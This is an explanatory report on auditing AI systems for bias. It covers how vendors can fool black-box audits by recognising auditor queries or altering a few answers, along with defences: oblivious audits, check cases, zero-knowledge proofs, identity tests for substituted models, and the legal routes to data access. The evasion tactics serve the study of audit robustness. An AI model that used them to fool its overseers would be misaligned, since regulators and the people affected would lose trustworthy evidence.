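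(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of people whose answers the vendor could change to widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group. If B is larger than N, the formula gives zero.

For example, suppose the list contains 500 men and 500 women, and the system selects half of each. To favour men, the vendor could accept the 250 rejected men and reject the 250 selected women, so N is 500. After an audit of 100 cases, the gap can grow by (500 − 100)/500 = 0.8. After an audit of 400, it can still grow by 0.2.

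These figures assume that the auditor checks only people whose answers the vendor would want to change. A representative sample would also include men the system already accepts and women it already rejects. Verma and colleagues derived another formula for samples that contain equal numbers from each group and show the same gap as the full list. In this example, only half the cases in such a sample limit what the vendor can change.

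| Cases audited | Possible growth in the gap, ideally targeted audit | Possible growth in the gap, balanced and representative audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.5 |

This is a worst case, in which the vendor wants as much bias as possible and its model can give any combination of answers. When Verma and colleagues tested real models, the gaps grew substantially less. With a simple model trained on the COMPAS data, the gap had very little room to grow once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases, because a simple model can't reject one woman without also rejecting others like her. But Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a vendor can override a few of its model's answers without retraining it.

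Vendors also update their systems for ordinary reasons, and an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a way to detect such changes. They sent language models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the 189 services they monitored. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer texts. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, reveal these probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change affects bias, but auditors can use it to decide when to test again.

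### When the vendor recognises the auditor

A vendor that knows which questions come from an auditor can answer them differently from other users' questions. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

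A vendor may need to alter only a few answers to hide a bias. In an audit of 200 people from each group, altering two answers is enough to reduce the measured gap by 0.01. An auditor with black-box access and no other evidence can't distinguish carefully altered answers from those of a fair system. The vendor's explanations don't prove fairness either, because a vendor can make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. The auditor therefore has to hide something from the vendor or find evidence that the vendor doesn't control.

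### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the vendor never learns which of its answers the auditor reads:

1. The vendor and the auditor agree on a long list of test cases.
2. The vendor runs its system on all of them and stores the answers in a database. It also gives the auditor a cryptographic digest that would expose any later change.
3. The auditor reads a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.

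The vendor has to process more cases than in an ordinary audit, but it doesn't have to modify its model or reveal more answers. In tests, a lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database and less than four seconds in an 8-gigabyte one.

This stops the vendor from altering only the answers that count, but it could still alter answers throughout the list. The auditor therefore includes some check cases for which it already knows the system's true answer, for example from the vendor's public service. If the vendor alters a share a of its answers, and each of k check cases has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching an altered answer is

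1 − (1 − q × a)ᵏ

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of this for a model trained on the COMPAS data whose vendor wanted to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164. In an ordinary audit, the vendor would have to alter 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 check cases would catch it 68% of the time. In an oblivious audit, the vendor would have to alter 156 of 2,778 answers, and the auditor would catch it 90% of the time. For a model that detects hate speech in several languages, the chance of catching the vendor rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smallest group made up 8% of the cases.

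The improvement comes from the vendor's uncertainty about the sample. A random sample can show a larger gap than the full list does, so a vendor that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to hide more than half the gap, and in the COMPAS example all of it. A vendor that accepts an even chance of failing would need to alter only about 78 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the check cases would catch it no more often.

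### Comparing two sources

Auditors can also compare the answers the vendor gives them with what ordinary users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a vendor that provides a special interface for auditors. The auditor sends most of its questions there, then checks some of the answers against the public interface.

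The two sources may not contain the same information. For example, the auditors' interface might list each applicant's gender, while the public application form asks only for a name. The researchers guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. At that rate, about seven of 127 comparisons would be mismatched even if the vendor were honest, so the auditor should suspect deception only if there are clearly more mismatches than that. In a simulated audit limited to 750 queries, an auditor who made 127 comparisons caught a deceptive vendor 70% of the time. More comparisons would raise that rate but leave fewer queries for measuring the gap.

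The auditor has to work out the expected number of mismatches from independent data, such as a census. If the vendor supplied that number, it could choose one high enough to explain away its own alterations. The method also assumes that the vendor can't recognise the auditor on the public interface.

This approach suits chatbots and social networks, which anyone can use. A hiring tool leased to employers may have no public version, so an auditor would probably need the employers' records.

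### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second source may still know some of the correct answers. For instance, it could collect posts that a content moderation system clearly ought to allow. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies audits that use a private set of such cases. A vendor that alters its answers to hide a gap will often introduce mistakes, so the auditor becomes suspicious if the system makes more mistakes on these cases than a good model should.

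The vendor supplies only its answers. The auditor pays to collect and label the data and has to keep it secret, because a vendor that knows the data can choose answers that look fair and are accurate enough to seem genuine.

In the researchers' experiments with employment records and celebrity photographs, vendors could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Auditing as many as 5,000 cases prevented this in only one of four tests, in which the model judged whether a celebrity was smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so the auditor could set a strict limit on mistakes. On harder tasks, even an honest vendor's model makes many mistakes, so a few more don't stand out. For most rejected job applicants, nobody knows the right answer.

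The method is weakest when the system's answers show a gap between the groups but the correct answers don't, which is also when the bias is least excusable. If the vendor alters the system's answers to look fair, they can move closer to the correct ones, so the auditor has no extra mistakes to find.

### Cryptographic proofs

A vendor can apply Kroll and colleagues' idea of a sealed commitment to a model's weights. It then supplies each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

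If the vendor gave these proofs to ordinary users as well as the auditor, it couldn't use one model for the audit and another for everyone else without being caught. Godinot and colleagues also mention methods that prove claims about fairness. One, by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), proves that a vendor trained a decision tree fairly. Another, by Franzese and colleagues (2025), certifies fairness on the data that a model receives in use.

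These are the strongest guarantees available, but the vendor has to cooperate, and producing the proofs can take a lot of computing power. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) considered the methods of the time too slow for large language models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Running the model on secure hardware that certifies what software it is running takes less computing power, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

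A proof also covers only the computation. It can show that the committed model rejected an applicant, but not that the information about the applicant was correct. A proof that a model is fair on a certain dataset is of little use if the vendor chose a dataset that makes the model look good.

### Does a service run the model it names?

Many companies sell access to language models that someone else developed. A company can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and its customers would then learn little from an audit of the advertised model. Outsiders can test for this without the company's help if they have a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison.

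Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the original models themselves. They gave each service and the original model the same prompts, about ten times each, and compared the replies. If a service was running the original model, its replies should differ from the original's only about as much as the original's replies differed from each other. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 of the 31 services (35%) failed.

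A failure doesn't prove deceit. The company may have compressed the model to save computing power, or added a hidden watermark to its text. Only two of the nine companies disclosed such changes. Some of the differences were as large as those between Llama and a different company's model. Even compression can affect bias. It brought back the political refusals that Perplexity had trained out of DeepSeek's R1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and says none of the tested companies knew the results before publication.

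Unofficial resellers did worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eleven of them (46%) failed an identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. One of Google's Gemini models answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such resellers, so some published findings about a chatbot's bias may describe a different chatbot.

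Newer tests are even cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Different models tend to choose different options most often, so 250 requests, costing less than five cents, are usually enough to detect a substitute model. But the test can't distinguish a different model from the right model with different settings.

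Honest companies often change a model's settings or add instructions, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on a model's text can mistake these changes for a substitute model. But a more tolerant test can miss real substitution. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted two earlier tests, including Gao's, to allow for honest variation. With 200 requests, neither could detect a service that used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies. TokenRhythm's own test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but the auditor needs the named model's weights to use it.

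Auditors could also use identity tests on a vendor's own service, comparing the replies they received during an audit with the ones ordinary users receive later. These tests could reveal that the vendor had replaced the whole model, but would probably miss an override that affected only a few people.

### Dishonest auditors

These defences assume that the auditor is honest, which legal rules on independence can encourage but not guarantee. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some auditors secretly work for the vendor. In these audits, organisations such as hospitals or employers pool their results because none has enough data alone. To protect people's privacy, each organisation shares only how many cases it tested from each group and how many of those received a positive decision. The others can't check these numbers,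 so a dishonest participant can invent them.

The researchers simulated an audit of a language model that judged whether comments about Christians and Muslims were toxic. The true gap between the two groups was about 0.23, but two dishonest auditors out of 22 could make the model look fair.

If the honest auditors ignored any results that differed sharply from the rest, they would also exclude a hospital with unusual patients. Biswas and colleagues instead have the auditors report in several rounds, and compare each auditor's new figures with its earlier ones. A dishonest auditor that keeps adjusting its figures to cancel out the honest results will look inconsistent, and the others then give its reports less weight. This reduced the error in the measured gap by up to 78% on average. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no clearly or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Nearly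 fair models were harder to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

The method requires nothing extra from the vendor, but it assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate. Because it looks for figures that change over time, it would probably also struggle to catch an auditor that reported the same false rates every round.

### What the deployer does with the answers

People could still face bias even if a vendor proved that the audited model was the one in use and that it was fair by the agreed measure. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of men and 30% of women, so its impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews 80% of the recommended men but only 60% of the recommended women, the interview rates are 24% and 18%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The employer could produce a similar gap by applying a stricter cut-off to jobs that more women apply for.

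No test of the model can detect this, because the model did nothing differently. An auditor would need the employer's records of who was recommended and who got an interview, and would have to trust that they were complete. Some relevant information may never have been recorded, as with the search keywords at Barcelona's employment agency.

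## Who can compel access, and who checks the auditors?

Employers and vendors rarely hand over such records because an outsider asks. But a regulator or court can order them to, researchers can collect data without permission, and employees can reveal what they know.

### Researchers' access to platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, gives researchers an unusually broad right to data. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study the "systemic risks" these services create. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list discrimination and harm to elections among those risks. A researcher could therefore ask LinkedIn for data on whether it shows the same jobs to men and women.

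Researchers who want data that is already public, such as posts, apply to the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, but they can work for a non-profit group. For non-public data, a researcher must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator, lists the conditions. Applicants must:

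- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- ask for no more data than they need
- study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them
- publish their results free of charge

The Irish regulator handles many of these requests because Meta, Google, TikTok and X have their European headquarters in Ireland. The conditions would probably exclude commercial auditing firms and newsrooms such as ProPublica, which exposed the disparity in COMPAS scores.

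The regulator normally has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't. The platform can then ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the changes, according to the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says commercial interests can justify stricter conditions on access but not an automatic refusal.

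Eighty working days is 16 weeks, so if X had kept its promise to publish new code every four weeks, its feed could have changed four times before the company received a request. A researcher could study the old feed only if X had kept the records.

Applications for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, so there is little to judge the system by. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers remained.

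The right also extends to ChatGPT. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest companies, added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) attributes this odd label to the law's lack of a category for AI platforms. When Convovo found that GPT-6.1 Sol favoured Democrats, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use. Records of ordinary use could settle that kind of dispute, although OpenAI might argue that the label covers only answers that draw on a web search.

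### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes two of the breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about who was behind an account, and its public database of advertisements was too incomplete and unreliable for researchers to use. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X also obstructed researchers who wanted public data, and that its application process was "fraught with obstacles".

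The decision led X to promise better access. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that X would process researchers' applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting data automatically). By comparison, bulk access cost $500,000 a year in 2023.

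X has six months to carry out the plan. It must then submit an outside audit of the changes and follow any recommendations. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to arrange the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, accusing the Commission of overreach. The EU's courts have mostly sided with the Commission so far. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon both lost challenges to their status as very large platforms and have appealed. Amazon won a temporary delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. Peers adds that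 the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA.

The Commission has accused other companies besides X of obstructing researchers. AliExpress made binding commitments on access to public data in June 2025, and in October the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

### Files on high-risk systems

The DSA doesn't cover most systems that employers, police or welfare offices use to judge people. The EU's AI Act classes many of these as high-risk and requires their vendors to examine the training data for likely biases. Vendors must also document how the system works, how they tested it, and how accurate it is for the groups it will affect. They have to keep this documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request.

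An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and if tests and documents were not enough. It must keep what it learns confidential. Applicants and journalists can see much less, mainly a short entry in an EU database, and the entries for police systems are not public.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Until those dates, the Act does not require vendors to create the file an investigator would want.

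### Lawsuits over hiring software

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. This process, called discovery, can produce evidence that no disclosure law covers. The hidden function in New York's DNA software was found because of a judge's order.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He could see when he was rejected, but not how Workday's software had scored him or anyone else.

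Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says employers make the decisions. The May ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

Workday had already argued that the group would be too large to notify, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. In July 2025 the judge extended the case to HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. The judge also ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on HiredScore's features, which no disclosure law had required it to do publicly.

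Discovery also has serious limits as a source of public knowledge. A plaintiff must first persuade a judge that the claim is plausible, which is hard without the records that would prove it. Mobley took more than two years to get the ruling on a group claim. Courts often let companies mark what they hand over as confidential, and if the parties settle, the public may never learn what the experts found.

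A lawsuit against Eightfold, another hiring software company, seeks a right of access that wouldn't require each applicant to sue. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a claim in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law written mainly for credit bureaus. They say Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 on their likely fit for a job, so its reports should count as consumer reports. If a court agrees, applicants could ask to see their files and dispute mistakes. Eightfold has denied secretly collecting data from social media, and says it uses information that applicants share or employers provide.

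The Eightfold claim is about secrecy and errors rather than bias. An applicant's own file might show that the software recorded the wrong degree, but it couldn't show that women received lower scores than men. To show that, someone would have to collect many files, as the journalists did with COMPAS scores, or obtain the company's records.

### Research without permission

Researchers can also collect data from volunteers or by testing a public service, but the vendor's terms often forbid it. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* says that before the DSA, independent researchers worked in a "legal gray zone" or depended on the platforms' cooperation.

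Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. The company said it was protecting privacy under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Sam Levine, then acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, replied that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. He now runs the department that enforces New York City's law on hiring audits.

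AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin, used a similar method on Instagram with about 1,500 volunteers. Its early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected in May 2021 that the project broke its terms and collected data about people who had not consented. AlgorithmWatch says the company threatened a "more formal engagement" if the problem wasn't resolved. Facebook denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July because it couldn't risk a lawsuit with such a large company.

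Facebook's privacy concern had some basis. Both tools ran on volunteers' computers, but an Instagram feed also contains other people's posts. Facebook had more reason to be careful after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, as Katyal recounts. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had helped collect them. But Facebook could have let the work continue and asked the researchers to remove other people's details.

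US law only partly protects this kind of research. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal judge held that breaking a website's terms in this way would not be a crime under the main computer hacking law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for the testing, and a university or another independent body could decide who qualifies. Without this second promise, a researcher who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions designed to produce racist answers could be mistaken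 for someone abusing it and suspended. Several companies already protected people looking for security flaws, but those policies often didn't cover research on bias, and some companies kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, but adoption has been limited. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who get around technical locks to study bias in generative AI. It said the obstacles researchers described came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which its exemptions can't remove. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour text for AI research. It protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. X's concession is narrower in some ways, since it covers only public data and eligible researchers,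 but a regulator can enforce it.

### Insiders

Employees may know about a bias that no outsider has thought to test for. Journalists learned of Amazon's biased hiring program and Facebook's halted research on race only because insiders told them. But when sources stay anonymous and release no documents, outsiders can't easily check the details.

Katyal argues that protecting whistleblowers could counter the secrecy around biased algorithms when governments are reluctant to act. Her example is Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. He risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements, and his account set off federal inquiries.

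A 2016 US law protects people from trade secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It wouldn't protect an engineer who gave the same secret to a journalist or a university. The engineer might also be unsure whether the law had been broken, since a gap in outcomes between groups can be lawful if the employer can justify it.

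Newer protections for AI workers often leave out bias. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The EU's general whistleblower rules are broader and, since August 2026, have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for these reports. But the Act's duties on high-risk systems have been postponed, so an employee who knows that a hiring tool was never tested for bias can't yet report that as a breach of those duties.

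### Who pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may be reluctant to upset the company that hired it. HireVue, which sells video interview software, had faced criticism for analysing applicants' faces. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission. In 2020 HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

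In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis and that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered only a ready-made assessment for hiring people at the start of their careers and did not examine facial analysis, but a reader of the announcement could easily have concluded that an independent expert had cleared the product critics were worried about. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the report relied on documents and interviews rather than the auditor's own tests of the models. HireVue let people download the report only if they gave their details and accepted restrictions on sharing it.

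The hiring company pymetrics gave its auditors more freedom. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and data in 2020 to check whether it removed models that failed the four-fifths guideline, as it claimed. Pymetrics paid the university about $104,000 and agreed that the researchers could publish their findings regardless of the outcome. The audit largely supported the company's claims. But it didn't test whether the games that pymetrics used to assess applicants predicted who would do a job well, and several of the company's employees were co-authors of the paper.

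| Audit | Who paid | What it covered | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, 2020 | The vendor | One type of assessment, without facial analysis | The vendor, which restricted sharing |
| Pymetrics, 2020 | The vendor | Whether the company followed its own fairness test | The researchers |
| Gender Shades, 2018 | Not the vendors | Whatever the researchers chose | The researchers |
| Large platforms under the DSA | The platform | Duties set by the law | The platform, which must publish |

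The best measurement of how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories polluted less.

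The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much who paid the auditors mattered by itself. Bias audits are also harder to check than smoke readings, which an inspector can repeat, because two honest auditors may disagree about how to measure bias. No one has run a comparable experiment on AI auditors, but they have the same reason to please a client who might hire them again.

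Auditors sometimes give unfavourable reports to the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The law defined what the auditor had to assess, and the public can read the result. Pornhub still refuses to introduce age checks across its whole site despite these findings.

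### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One defines a class of state-approved verifiers, and the other creates a register of auditors.

The first law requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, but one might do so because an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from its AI system.

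The register opens in January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the second law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work, take on a client if another financial interest would compromise them, or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed that rule.

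The auditor must describe the scope of the audit and any important evidence it could not see. This information would have been useful in HireVue's case, but the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law protects auditors' employees from retaliation when they report their employer's violations to the state, but not when they reveal what they learned about a client.

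Both laws concern audits of the controls a company needs "for compliance with state law", and neither mentions bias. A press release from the California State Senate describes the first law as a voluntary framework for AI safety. An audit of an employer's controls against bias could still qualify, because California's discrimination rules are also state law. But an employer could argue that its bias test wasn't "necessary" for compliance, since those rules encourage testing for bias without requiring it.

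The laws therefore regulate some of the people who might carry out a bias audit, but they don't require anyone to get one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a separate California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits. Illinois requires annual audits for developers of the most advanced models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but that law is about catastrophic risks.

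The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register could lend credibility to poor work. The final text only partly addresses this objection. It tells auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" and says that registration is not an endorsement.

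### The risks of forced access

Companies object that each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without paying for its development. Leaked decision records could reveal who had applied for welfare or been arrested. The Cambridge Analytica case shows that researchers with academic posts don't always handle data responsibly.

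A company can give outsiders access to its data or models without handing over copies. Under the DSA, a regulator can have researchers analyse a platform's data in a secure environment. The platform can't restrict their analytical tools unless the regulator's conditions allow it. For models, an interface can run an auditor's tests on the company's own computers.

Regulators can also increase access in stages, much as Cofone and Strandburg propose for disclosure. An auditor would get individual records only if the groups' rates differed, and could test the model only if the records didn't explain why. Most companies would then never have to open their models. The AI Act applies this principle to source code. If the sequence is strict, though, a company can dispute every stage and delay the investigation until it has replaced the system, and the first figures can miss a bias like the one in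 Optum's algorithm.

Cost is a more serious problem for small vendors, because preparing data and supervising auditors costs about the same however many customers a product has. The DSA avoids this by imposing its data access duties only on the largest platforms, and the AI Act lets small companies use a simpler form for their technical files. Exempting small vendors altogether would be harder to justify in hiring or policing, where a company with a few dozen employees can sell a system used to judge millions of people.
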